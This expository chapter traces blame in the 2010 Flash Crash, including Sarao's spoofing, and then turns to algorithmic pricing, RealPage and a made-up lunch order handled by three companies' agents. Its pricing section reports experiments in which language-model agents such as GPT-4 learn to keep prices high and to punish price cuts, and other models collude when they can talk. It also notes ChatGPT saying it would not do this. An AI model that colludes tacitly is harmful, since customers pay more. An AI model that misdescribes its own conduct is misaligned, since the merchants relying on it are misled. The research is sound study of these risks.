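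Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause automatically if prices moved too far, so that a person could check that the data were right and that it was safe to go on. Around 2:45, many of these systems paused. Some firms then resumed trading at less generous prices, but a significant number stayed out of the market. Meanwhile, the fall had triggered stop orders from ordinary investors, whose brokers now had to sell in a market with few buyers. As a result, the prices of some shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

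In some cases, the only quotes left were stub quotes. Market makers in shares often had to quote a price at all times, and a firm that didn't want to trade could meet this obligation by offering to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000. Orders to trade at any available price went through at those prices. The obligation to quote, which nobody had in the E-mini market, gave little protection in the share market because it allowed such quotes.

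About two billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, and over 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. After the close, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator agreed to cancel those trades as clearly erroneous. This spared many small investors severe losses, but sales at half the earlier price still stood because they fell short of the 60% threshold.

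### What the account records show

Kirilenko and colleagues used CFTC records that outsiders never see. For each trade in the June 2010 E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May, the records gave the buyer's and seller's accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second and which side had accepted an existing offer. They sorted the more than 15,000 accounts that traded by how they behaved, because traders in this market had no official labels such as "market maker".

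To count as an intermediary, an account had to meet three tests over 3, 4 and 5 May. It had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of those days. Its net position at the end of the day had to average no more than 5% of the contracts it traded that day. Its position from minute to minute had to stay close to its closing position, typically within 0.5% of the contracts it traded that day. The 16 intermediaries with the most trades became the "High Frequency Traders", and the rest, nearly 200 on an average day, became the "Market Makers".

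An account kept its label on 6 May however it behaved that day. This was sensible because a study that removed firms from a category for building up large positions during the crash could hardly find that firms in that category had done so. The economists classified all other accounts day by day. Fundamental Buyers and Sellers ended the day with a net change in position of at least 15% of their trading volume, Small Traders traded fewer than 10 contracts, and the rest were Opportunistic Traders, who probably included many arbitrageurs.

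The results show that the high-frequency firms kept trading on 6 May. Their share of trading fell from 34% on the three earlier days to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded far more contracts than usual. They accepted someone else's offer in about half of their trading and had their own offers accepted in the other half, roughly the same split as on the earlier days.

The 16 high-frequency trading accounts and the Market Makers held too few contracts to absorb the selling. The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. Just before the low, Fundamental Sellers had sold about 30,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers had bought. Opportunistic Traders took most of this difference, probably because many of them could offset the futures they bought by selling shares. That explanation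 fits the regulators' account of how the fall spread to the stock market.

The economists also compared, second by second, each group's change in inventory with recent price changes. Market Makers tended to buy as the price fell and sell as it rose, as in textbook accounts. High Frequency Traders did the reverse in the first few seconds after a price change, and this relationship did not change significantly during the crash. They could still accumulate contracts over several minutes of a falling market, as they did early in the crash. The Market Makers' pattern did change, but they kept the contracts they had bought until after the five-second pause, while the high-frequency firms sold about 2,000 shortly before it.

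The firms could have done harm on 6 May even though their way of trading did not change. Selling quickly into a small dip may make little difference on a normal day, when others are waiting to buy, but a great deal when the order book is almost empty. The statistics can't establish how much difference it made that day, because prices and trading affect each other within the same second, so Kirilenko and colleagues make no causal claim from them. The records also cover only completed trades, so they would not show a firm cancelling its offers to buy as the market fell. The study can therefore show that the firms went on trading, but not that they kept the book as full as before.

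### What each program was built to do

Nearly every program in these accounts did what its owner had designed it to do.

| Program or order | Its purpose | Its effect on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund's sell program | Sell 75,000 contracts in step with the market's volume | Sold faster as other firms passed contracts around |
| High-frequency trading programs | Make small, quick profits while holding few contracts | Raised volume without absorbing much of the selling |
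| Arbitrage trading | Profit when futures and shares move out of line | Supported the E-mini and carried the selling into shares |
| Firms' automatic pauses | Stop trading on prices that might be wrong | Removed buyers from the share markets |
| Investors' stop orders | Limit an investor's losses | Sold shares when few buyers were left |
| CME's Stop Logic | Interrupt a cascade of stop orders | Halted the E-mini for five seconds, after which it recovered |

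None of these owners built a program to produce a crash, and most had good reason to want to avoid one. (American authorities later charged a London trader with manipulating the E-mini, but even he stood to gain from small price movements and didn't need a collapse.) The sell program's rule made sense if volume was a good guide to the number of buyers, but much of the volume at 2:45 came from firms whose own rules prevented them from holding contracts for long. Their rules were sound too, since a company that keeps its holdings small is less likely to go bankrupt in a falling market. The mutual fund company and the trading firms had no access to each other's code, and testing any one program on its own would probably not have revealed the danger.

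The programs that interacted in the crash were simple. They were artificial agents in the broad sense that they acted without step-by-step human direction, but they followed fixed rules that people had written and did not learn. The high-frequency firms' code isn't public, and they may have tuned it on past prices, but limits on holdings and fast reactions to price changes are enough to explain the behaviour in the records. The sell program did not slow down as the price fell because its owner had chosen a rule that did not depend on price.

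## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010: who was blamed, and on what evidence

The staffs of the CFTC and SEC traced the Flash Crash to a mutual fund company's sell program in a volatile market and accused nobody of wrongdoing. In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, and American prosecutors alleged that he had contributed to the crash. Some economists who have studied the crash with other data doubt one or both of these accounts.

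### The mutual fund company

The regulators' report did not name the company, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* noted that the press had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. The regulators' figures support a simple argument that the crash depended on its sale. By 2:45 p.m., investors' net sales had exceeded other investors' net purchases by about 30,000 contracts, and the company's program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, the remaining sellers would have found enough buyers, assuming everyone else had behaved the same way. Some sellers were probably reacting to the fall, which strengthens the argument, but some buyers probably came in only because prices had dropped, which weakens it.

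Waddell & Reed told its customers that it did not believe its trading was the cause. The CME, which runs the E-mini market, also objected to the official account. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the CME argued that such a trade was too small, or too common, to explain such an extreme event. Waddell & Reed had sold as many contracts before without a crash, though far more slowly.

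The market-data firm Nanex argued that Waddell & Reed's program never sent orders that would trade immediately, only offers that waited for a buyer. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), which used data from Waddell & Reed itself, found that about half the orders waited and half sold at once. The program was therefore less aggressive than its critics suggest, but more aggressive than Nanex claimed.

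Its harshest critic was Lawrence Harris, a finance professor at the University of Southern California. He called the sale by far the primary cause that researchers had identified, and said that an inexperienced trader had "foolishly submitted too large an order" through software that set off a destructive feedback loop. Harris had a reason to stress causes other than Sarao, because he was giving evidence for Sarao in the extradition case *The Government of the United States of America v Navinder Singh Sarao*, which Purdy (2016) decided as district judge.

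Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reached a milder version of the same conclusion in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*. They simulated a market with two fast traders and a third participant who represented everyone else and traded at random. Whenever the price fell by two steps in quick succession, a fast trader sold to every buyer at the best price and then offered to buy one step lower. They counted a price move of 5% within about a minute as a crash. None of 100 runs ended in a crash when the third participant took 80% of the turns, and 53 did when it took half. When they tilted this participant slightly towards selling, to imitate the fund's order, the number of runs ending in a crash rose to 2 and 68 respectively.

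The sale made crashes more likely in this model, but the number of ordinary traders left in the market mattered more. The model can show only that the official account is possible, because its designers programmed the fast traders to pass contracts on.

### The high-frequency firms

In a 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediacy, that is, by insisting on trading at once, ahead of slower participants. In the published version, they claimed more cautiously that the firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

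The evidence for the stronger claim comes from trading just before price changes. Kirilenko and colleagues looked at the last 100 contracts traded at the best buying price before it dropped. On the three days before the crash, the 16 high-frequency accounts did about 55% of the selling in those contracts, compared with their usual share of 34%. In the first 100 contracts at the new, lower price, their share was only 15%. The figures for price rises were almost a mirror image, and the pattern on 6 May was similar. The fast firms tend to trade at the old price just before it changes, leaving slower traders to trade at the new, worse price.

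This is costly for anyone who offers to buy in a falling market, since the fast firms will sell to them just before their price goes out of date. It may have discouraged some of the buyers needed on 6 May. But the firms traded like this every day, usually without serious consequences, and they had no obligation to hold contracts or keep offering prices. Each could also say that the others would have sold if it had not. As with the clerks who could each have signed the same permit, this excuse does not rule out that some of the firms were causes, but it makes it hard to pick out one.

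### The exchanges and the links between them

Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the connections between markets. Normally, arbitrageurs pass part of a large E-mini sale on to buyers of shares. If they stop, the seller can rely only on buyers in the E-mini market. The two researchers compared prices across markets using snapshots of the order books taken 25 milliseconds apart. They placed the breakdown of the link between markets at about 2:44:27, a minute before the E-mini reached its low, and its recovery at about 2:53. In a summary for INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, they add that the shares whose prices first diverged from their prices elsewhere were also the first to crash.

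They call this evidence "suggestive", which seems right. The E-mini had been falling fast for about three minutes by 2:44:27, so the breakdown could explain the last and steepest part of the fall but not its beginning. Their study also makes the fund look like a victim, because a seller who can reach only local buyers gets much lower prices. That makes it even less likely that anyone at the company wanted a crash, though it doesn't rule out carelessness.

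Aldrich and colleagues checked whether the markets had lost contact with each other, using every recorded change to the visible order books, timed to the millisecond or better. Until the five-second pause at 2:45:28, buy and sell orders on Nasdaq followed E-mini price changes within seven or eight milliseconds, so the data connections were working while prices drifted apart. After the pause, Nasdaq's orders stopped following the E-mini until about 2:55. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that many arbitrageurs had reached the limits on how much they could hold.

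They also found a flaw in the public record of share trades. Firms that trade away from the exchanges report their trades afterwards, and from 2:42:45 some of these reports arrived later and later. Firms then had to mark a report as late only after 90 seconds, so for about three and a half minutes the feed mixed old prices with current ones. The researchers counted quarter-second intervals in which reported prices for the index fund SPY differed by more than 50 cents. They found 878 on 6 May and no more than one on any other day they sampled.

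The researchers estimate that share prices began to rise only about 15 seconds after E-mini trading resumed, when the feed briefly stopped. Programs that relied on the feed may have left the market because they could not tell which prices were real. If so, the CME's pause contributed less to the recovery than the official account suggests. But heavy trading may equally well have caused the delays. The researchers call the idea preliminary, and settling the matter would require knowing which feeds the trading programs used. No firm seems to have broken the reporting rule, whose 90-second limit regulators have since shortened to 30 seconds and then to 10.

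### Navinder Sarao

Prosecutors filed a sealed complaint against Sarao in February 2015. A grand jury later charged him with one count of wire fraud, ten of commodities fraud, ten of market manipulation and one of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can accept them. The CFTC (2015) sued him separately for "a massive effort to manipulate" the E-mini. Fortune's *Accused flash crash trader tells UK court I did nothing wrong* (2015) reports that he said at a hearing in London, "I've not done anything wrong apart from being good at my job."

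The most detailed account of Sarao's trading is the sworn statement of an FBI agent, LaBerta (2015), in *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. In 2009 Sarao asked a software company for a function that would cancel his orders if the market came close to them. He then used a program to place several large sell orders at once, usually a few price steps above the best offer, where nobody would accept them yet. When the price moved, the program moved the orders with it. Other traders could see the orders but not who had placed them, and the orders made it look as if heavy selling was coming. According to the prosecution's analysts, Sarao sold contracts while the program was running and bought them back slightly cheaper. When he switched it off and the price recovered, he did the reverse.

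On 6 May, Sarao ran the program continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. Eastern time. He began with five offers of 600 contracts each and added a sixth at about 2:13, bringing the total to 3,600 contracts. The program changed or replaced the orders more than 19,000 times, and none of them traded. They made up 20% to 29% of all visible offers to sell. When he cancelled them at 2:40:12, their total size nearly equalled that of all visible offers to buy. The rapid fall began about a minute later.

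HuffPost UK's *Trader Accused Over Wall Street 'Flash Crash' Can Be Extradited, Judge Rules* reports that Sarao's lawyers called the idea of a causal link "nonsense" and said he had stopped trading an hour before the plunge. LaBerta gives the time of cancellation as 1:40 in Chicago, which is 2:40 in New York, so the discrepancy may come from the difference in time zones. Sarao was also still placing orders after the time his lawyers gave. Between 1:33 and 2:45 p.m. Eastern time, he placed 135 smaller offers, totalling 32,046 contracts, and cancelled all but three.

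The defence argued that the orders were real, since any trader could have accepted them if the price had reached them. Harris said that traders cancel 99% of all orders on the exchange, and that other traders who reacted to Sarao's orders did so "of their own volition". This last argument is weak if the orders were a deception, because people who act on a false signal have not chosen freely. Also, many of those who reacted were programs, whose responses their owners had fixed in advance.

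In February 2009 Sarao wrote to a programmer, "If I am short I want to spoof it", meaning that he wanted to push the price down when he stood to gain from a fall. He also complained that other traders kept "hitting" his spoofs, which cost him money. Purdy, who was deciding only on extradition, found the emails a powerful basis for concluding that Sarao intended manipulation, and approved the extradition in March 2016. But he found that the causes of the crash "cannot on any view be laid wholly or mostly at Navinder Sarao's door".

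### Testing whether the layered orders moved the price

The prosecution's expert, Terrence Hendershott of the University of California, found that the E-mini's price typically fell while Sarao's program was active and rebounded when he turned it off. On 6 May, the price fell after he turned it off. The program could have helped cause the crash only if its effect outlasted its orders, for example because they had already frightened buyers away. That is possible, but the usual fall and rebound does not show it.

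Aldrich and colleagues tested the effect on 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. For each five-second interval, they compared the surplus of sell orders over buy orders with the price change in the next interval. An extra 2,400 contracts on offer where Sarao usually placed his orders was followed by an average fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of one percent). The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the minutes before its low. Even the tiny effect they measured was statistically significant only when they included 6 May. They suspect that Sarao's program happened to be very active on a day when the market fell for other reasons.

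The test measures an average effect over a few seconds, mostly on ordinary days, though a more elaborate model in the same paper extends this to about two minutes. A large block of sell orders that stayed in place for more than two hours on a nervous day might have had a different effect. The measured effect is stronger when 6 May is included, which is also what one would expect if such orders mattered only in a fragile market. The paper acknowledges that nobody can rule this out if trading programs were looking for imbalances deep in the order book. Still, the same surplus of sell orders appeared on several days in late April and early May without a crash. The prosecution had evidence of a pattern in small price movements but no comparable evidence about a large one.

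### The guilty plea and the sentence

After his extradition, Sarao pleaded guilty on 9 November 2016 (National Law Review, *Flash Crash Derivatives Trader Navinder Singh Sarao Settles Spoofing Case*) to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In settling the civil case, he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010 (CFTC, 2016).

In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced Navinder Sarao to the roughly four months he had already served in a British prison and a year of home confinement. Prosecutors had not asked for more prison time, citing his cooperation and his autism. The crash could have affected his sentence, because the American sentencing guidelines count reasonably foreseeable financial harm as loss in fraud cases. Aldrich and colleagues had argued that a crash was not reasonably foreseeable, because he had used the same methods on many other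 days without one.

### The regulators, and the five years before anyone was charged

Regulators controlled some of the conditions for the crash. They allowed market makers to meet their obligations with offers to buy at a cent, and allowed trade reports to be 90 seconds late. Afterwards they introduced five-minute halts for individual shares whose prices move too far. However, changing a rule after an accident doesn't prove that the old one was negligent, and it is hard to judge without hindsight which of these gaps the regulators should have closed beforehand.

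The official investigation missed Sarao. James Moser, who oversaw the CFTC's work on the report as its acting chief economist in 2010, told Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015) that investigators had the entire order book from the CME but did not look for spoofing because it was not on their radar. The account records that Kirilenko and colleagues used could not have revealed the spoofing, because they contain only completed trades and Sarao's layered orders never traded. The regulators learned about him from an outsider who had spent hundreds of hours on the data and brought an analysis to the CFTC.

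Congress first banned spoofing by name in July 2010, two months after the crash, and the ban took effect a year later. This is probably why the only spoofing charge in the criminal complaint against Sarao concerns 10 March 2014. Prosecutors had to treat what he did on the day of the crash as fraud and manipulation, and intent is hard to prove for those charges without evidence such as his emails.

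The exchange and Sarao's broker had noticed him much earlier. In March 2010, the CME told the broker that in five minutes traders had received 1,613 messages rejecting their attempts to trade with orders Sarao had already cancelled. A broker employee saw that he was using an automated program, and the broker warned him that such cancellations were not allowed. Sarao replied that he had only been showing a friend what high-frequency traders did all day.

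On 6 May, the CME wrote to Navinder Sarao about his earlier orders, reminding him to place orders only in good faith. Later that month he told his broker that he had telephoned the exchange "and told em to kiss my ass". In July he assured a German exchange that he entered and deleted every order by hand. His lies slowed the investigation, but the CME and the broker knew enough in March to ask him harder questions, and either could have stopped him before the crash.

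### Who meets the conditions for blame

None of the candidates for blame was forced to act as they did, so blame depends on what they contributed to the crash, what they could have known, and whether they did anything wrong.

| Candidate | Part in the crash | Reason to expect harm | Wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waddell & Reed | Probably necessary for a fall of this size | A nervous market, and a slower sale of its own to compare with | Broke no rule that anyone has alleged, but arguably careless |
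| High-frequency firms | Probably made the fall faster | Each knew its own limits but not those of the others | No duty to hold contracts or to keep quoting |
| CME and other exchanges | Failing links may have worsened the fall | The CME knew that stop orders could cascade, and had a safeguard | Hard to show for the crash; too lenient with Sarao |
| Regulators | Permitted rules that made the market more fragile | Hard to judge without hindsight | Missed the spoofing, but after the crash |
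| Sarao | Small on the best available test, perhaps none | Knew that he was misleading other traders | Admitted fraud and spoofing |

Sarao pleaded guilty to two crimes, neither of which requires a crash. To convict someone of spoofing, prosecutors have to show that he placed orders intending to cancel them. On 4 May 2010, when there was no crash, Sarao used the same technique and made $876,823, about $2,000 less than on 6 May.

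His admissions in the civil case connect him more closely to the crash, but still only indirectly. The CFTC's summary says the court order found that he contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. It adds that, according to the regulators' preliminary findings, such an imbalance contributed to a loss of buyers, which with other events contributed to the crash. His contribution could have shrunk at each step until it was too small to measure. The order also records an agreement between the two sides, so no court tested its account of the crash against the evidence. FindKnowDo's sceptical commentary, *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, notes that the CFTC accused him of the same conduct thousands of times over several years, which suggests that this conduct was habitual and does not explain why 6 May was different.

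Holding Sarao responsible for the whole crash would require showing that his part in it was substantial and that he could have foreseen something like it. Thompson's standard requires a person to foresee only that harm of that kind was likely, so Sarao would not have a complete defence even if nobody could have foreseen the crash itself. He knew that he was giving false information to a market that was already falling, and he preferred volatile days because they were the most profitable. But the harm he could expect was a small loss to each trader he misled, and he deserves blame for that whatever caused the crash.

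Navinder Sarao became the person most associated with the crash because, in Feinberg's terms, we single out as "the cause" the factor that departs from what we expect, and he was the only candidate who had clearly broken the law. Waddell & Reed's sale was ordinary but probably had a larger effect. Its program ignored price in a market that was visibly short of buyers. Whoever chose the program could have set a price limit or spread the sale over the afternoon, as the company had done before. That choice may have been careless, even if the person had no way of knowing how other firms' programs would react. The regulators' report did not name the company or the person who made the choice.

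## Pricing software that raises prices without an agreement

Investigators of the Flash Crash could identify one trader who had broken the law, but pricing software may cause customers to overpay even when no seller has agreed with a rival to raise prices or intended to raise them together. By 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing, and some programs now learn their pricing strategies from experience.

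In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) started the current debate by showing that simple learning programs can come to do this on their own.

### How two programs learn not to undercut each other

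In their simulated market, two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 a unit to make. If we scale sales to 100 units, a seller charging p₁ against a rival charging p₂ sells

100 × e^(8 − 4p₁) ÷ [e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1]

units, where the final 1 represents customers who buy neither product. At $1.47 each, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A single company that owned both sellers would charge $1.92.

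| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 |
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |

If only today's profit mattered, A would cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 and earn $41 instead of $34. B would then do better by cutting its own price, and repeated cuts would bring both prices down to $1.47. But suppose any cut leads to one period at $1.47, after which both return to $1.92. A then earns $41 in the first period and $22 in the second, a total of $63, when it could have earned $68 by leaving its price alone.

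The programs also count profits in later periods, valuing a dollar in the next period at 95 cents today. Earning $34 in every period is therefore worth $680. A price cut raises that to $687 if B ignores it, but lowers it to $676 if B responds with a one-period price war.

Neither program knows any of this at the start. Each uses a method called Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. There are 15 possible prices, so the table has a row for each of the 225 combinations of prices that the sellers could have charged in the last period, and a column for each price the program could charge next. Each entry estimates the total future profit from choosing that price in that situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often as time goes on. It then corrects the entry it has just used:

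new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate for the new situation)

Suppose A tries $1.66 while B is charging $1.92. The $41 profit raises A's estimate for the cut. But B has earned only $20, and when it experiments with a lower price in this situation, it earns more. B therefore learns to lower its price when A does, though nobody wrote a rule telling it to punish A. A's profits after a cut are now poor, which lowers its estimate for the cut through the last term of the formula. Eventually A's table has a higher number for staying at $1.92 than for undercutting.

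Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. On a scale from 0% (competitive profits) to 100% (monopoly profits), profits reached about 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. High prices alone would not prove collusion, since a program might not have learned that cutting its price would be profitable. The economists therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other promptly cut its price too, and in most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. Programs that had no memory of past prices or gave no weight to future profits charged nearly competitive prices, so the high prices seem to depend on the programs punishing price cuts.

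### The training objection and language models

At a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down. If they changed prices every five minutes, this would take eight years, and a company would lose money on random prices in the meantime. Other critics argue that competitors could exploit such programs. Calvano and colleagues pointed out that profits start to rise much earlier and that companies could train their programs in simulations first. When they paired trained programs with new partners, though, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, as each new pair learned to cooperate.

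Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, need no such training, because their developers have already trained them on large amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each copy saw both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers told each copy to make its user's long-run profit its top priority, but did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program.

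The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One added a reminder not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that a seller who charges less than its competitor typically sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both, but the profitability reminder, which a shopkeeper could easily write without suspecting its effect, led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

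The researchers then reset earlier runs and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model's next price rose on average by about 5% of the monopoly markup. This is good evidence that worry about price wars is one cause of the high prices, although the replacement also erased some of the model's other notes.

In February 2026 they repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the profitability reminder. The average price was $1.79, about 22% above the competitive price. In related work in 2025, they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported in 2026 that models with other ways to communicate used them to collude.

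### Do the results survive in a messier market?

Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple. Real sellers differ from one another, and there are often more than two. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such differences in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

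| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2%, or 8% if the program keeps learning |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
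| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results partly support the critics. Collusion weakened when the sellers used different kinds of program or had different goals, and it practically vanished with five sellers. But a difference in size between the models hardly mattered, as the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues had also found high prices when the two sellers used different instructions, and when they told both sellers to prefer earlier profits to later ones. So changing the wording of a goal does not reliably prevent high prices, although a much shorter horizon did in Keppo's experiment.

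Other experiments extend the concern beyond sellers who set prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market among themselves. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers, without any agreement, separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

### German petrol stations

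*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) looked for the effect in a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available by mid-2017. The economists had detailed, frequent price data but did not know which stations had bought the software, so they tested each station's prices for the kind of abrupt change that automated pricing would produce. Many of the changes they found happened around the time they expected stations to adopt the software.

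A station might adopt the software for reasons that also affect its profits, such as a new competitor, so comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate the software's effect. The economists therefore used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. This separates the software's effect from local conditions, as long as headquarters' decisions affect a station's margin only through the software.

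In this early version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins (the difference between the price and the station's cost) by 9%, but only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. A margin of 8 cents a litre, for example, would rise to just over 10. A later version, which the economist Harrington (2024) quotes, reports the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

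If the software only helped stations to price more skilfully, a station without competitors should have gained from it too. The pattern therefore points to weaker competition. The study can't show how competition weakened, because it observed prices and not how the programs worked. The programs may not have been independent, since stations across Germany widely adopted software from a single supplier, a2i Systems, according to Harrington. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an article based on the same study, discusses possible collusion among stations that adopted one company's software.

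### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Department of Justice and several states sued it under competition law. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their rentals, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. On this theory, the landlords' arrangements with RealPage to pool the information took the place of the agreement usually required under competition law, so the landlords did not need to talk to one another. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software to set rents for about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

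RealPage has publicly argued that landlords make their own decisions and can reject its recommendations. Its settlement with the Department of Justice did not require it to admit wrongdoing. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, RealPage agreed to stop calculating rents from unaffiliated landlords' confidential data. A pro-enforcement group criticised the deal, but the government told the court that it fully resolved the problem (Perlman 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). In May 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon 2026) reported that a federal judge had approved the deal. North Carolina's own case was still active then.

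Renters brought separate class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Both the federal case against RealPage and the renters' case ended in settlements, so neither produced a verdict on whether the landlords had fixed rents.

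### Who could answer for the high prices

If the government's account is right, many hands were involved in the RealPage case, but there are still people to hold responsible. One company collected the data, designed the software and knew that its customers competed with each other. It could change the design, and a court could order it to. Investigators could also ask each landlord what it knew about the source of the recommendations.

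Suppose instead that two merchants each buy a language model and tell it to maximise long-run profit. Both merchants contribute to the high prices that result, since neither program could keep prices up alone, and nobody forces them to use the software. But they may not know what the programs are doing. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it replied no. A cautious merchant could ask the same question, believe the answer and still end up overcharging customers.

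It is also hard to say what the merchants did wrong. Competition authorities typically pursue explicit agreements, and Calvano and colleagues note that their programs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action". The law has been lenient towards tacit collusion partly because economists and lawyers thought people would find it extremely difficult to sustain, and partly because it is hard to remedy. A court can't easily order a shopkeeper to undercut the shop next door, though it can forbid rivals to exchange confidential data.

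The merchants' ignorance will become a weaker excuse as these experiments become better known. In May 2026 a Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Merchants can also tell their models not to collude, and Keppo and colleagues found that language models respond to explicit instructions of this kind. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which they could not do with a human manager. Such a test could show that the program punishes price cuts, but that would not be enough to convict the company under a law that requires an agreement.

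If both merchants use the same model, its developer could be responsible. But a developer that sells a general-purpose model does not pool the merchants' confidential data and may not know that they compete. Fish and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars. Sellers come close to an agreement, however, if they choose a program because they understand that their rivals use it and that it will help keep prices stable. One American law firm tells its clients to treat this as a warning sign.

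Rival German fuel stations may have bought their pricing software from the same supplier. In that case, an investigator could examine the supplier's design and data, as the US government did with RealPage. If they bought from different suppliers and the programs learned to keep prices high on their own, drivers have paid more and cannot recover the money from anyone under competition law.

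## One AI service built by many companies

The owners of the German pricing programs may never have meant them to work together, but companies also combine their programs on purpose to deliver what looks to a customer like a single service. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call this an algorithmic supply chain in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. Several organisations contribute to an AI system, and the data that flows between them turns their contributions into one result.

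In some newer products, an AI agent chooses some of the contributors while it works. Srinivasan, a law student, describes a case in which company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's agent. In the invented example below, X's agent calls both of the others.

### A lunch order that passes through three companies

A caterer takes orders through a business assistant that company X sells. A customer orders lunch and mentions that she is allergic to sesame. The usual salad dressing is out of stock, so X's coordinating agent searches a directory of outside agents and asks one from company Y to find a substitute. Y's agent picks a dressing and returns the supplier's short description, "lemon dressing with herbs". X's agent sends this description to an allergen checker from company Z, which returns "no allergens found", and X's agent confirms the order. The dressing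 contains sesame paste, and the customer is hospitalized.

Each agent worked as specified. Y promises in its documentation to provide a similar product and the supplier's description, but not a full list of ingredients. Z promises in its documentation to find any allergens mentioned in the text. X designed its agent to confirm an order unless another agent reports a problem. The harm arose because X's agent treated "no allergens found" as meaning there were none.

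| Party | What it chose | What it could see | What would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caterer | To let the assistant confirm orders without a person checking them | The customer's request and the confirmed order | Reading the label before serving |
| X | The rule for confirming orders, and the directory its agent could choose from | The allergy, Y's description and Z's reply | Refusing to confirm without a full list of ingredients |
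| Y | To match products by taste, price and stock | A request for a dressing, without the allergy | Returning the full list, or a warning that the description was incomplete |
| Z | To check only the words it receives | The description, but not the product or the customer | Returning "cannot tell" for a text that isn't a list of ingredients |

All four contributed by the but-for test, but not equally. Cobbe and colleagues argue that accountability should depend on who performs the functions that determine the outcome, and that firms providing only supporting services may bear none. X's part seems the most important because it wrote the rule that treated the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, and only its agent had the allergy information, the description and Z's reply at the same time.

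### How far each company can see

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a participant cannot see. Companies generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often nobody further away. The caterer knows X and may never have heard of Y or Z. Z knows that X's agent sent it some text, but not that the text came from Y or that the answer would affect someone's meal.

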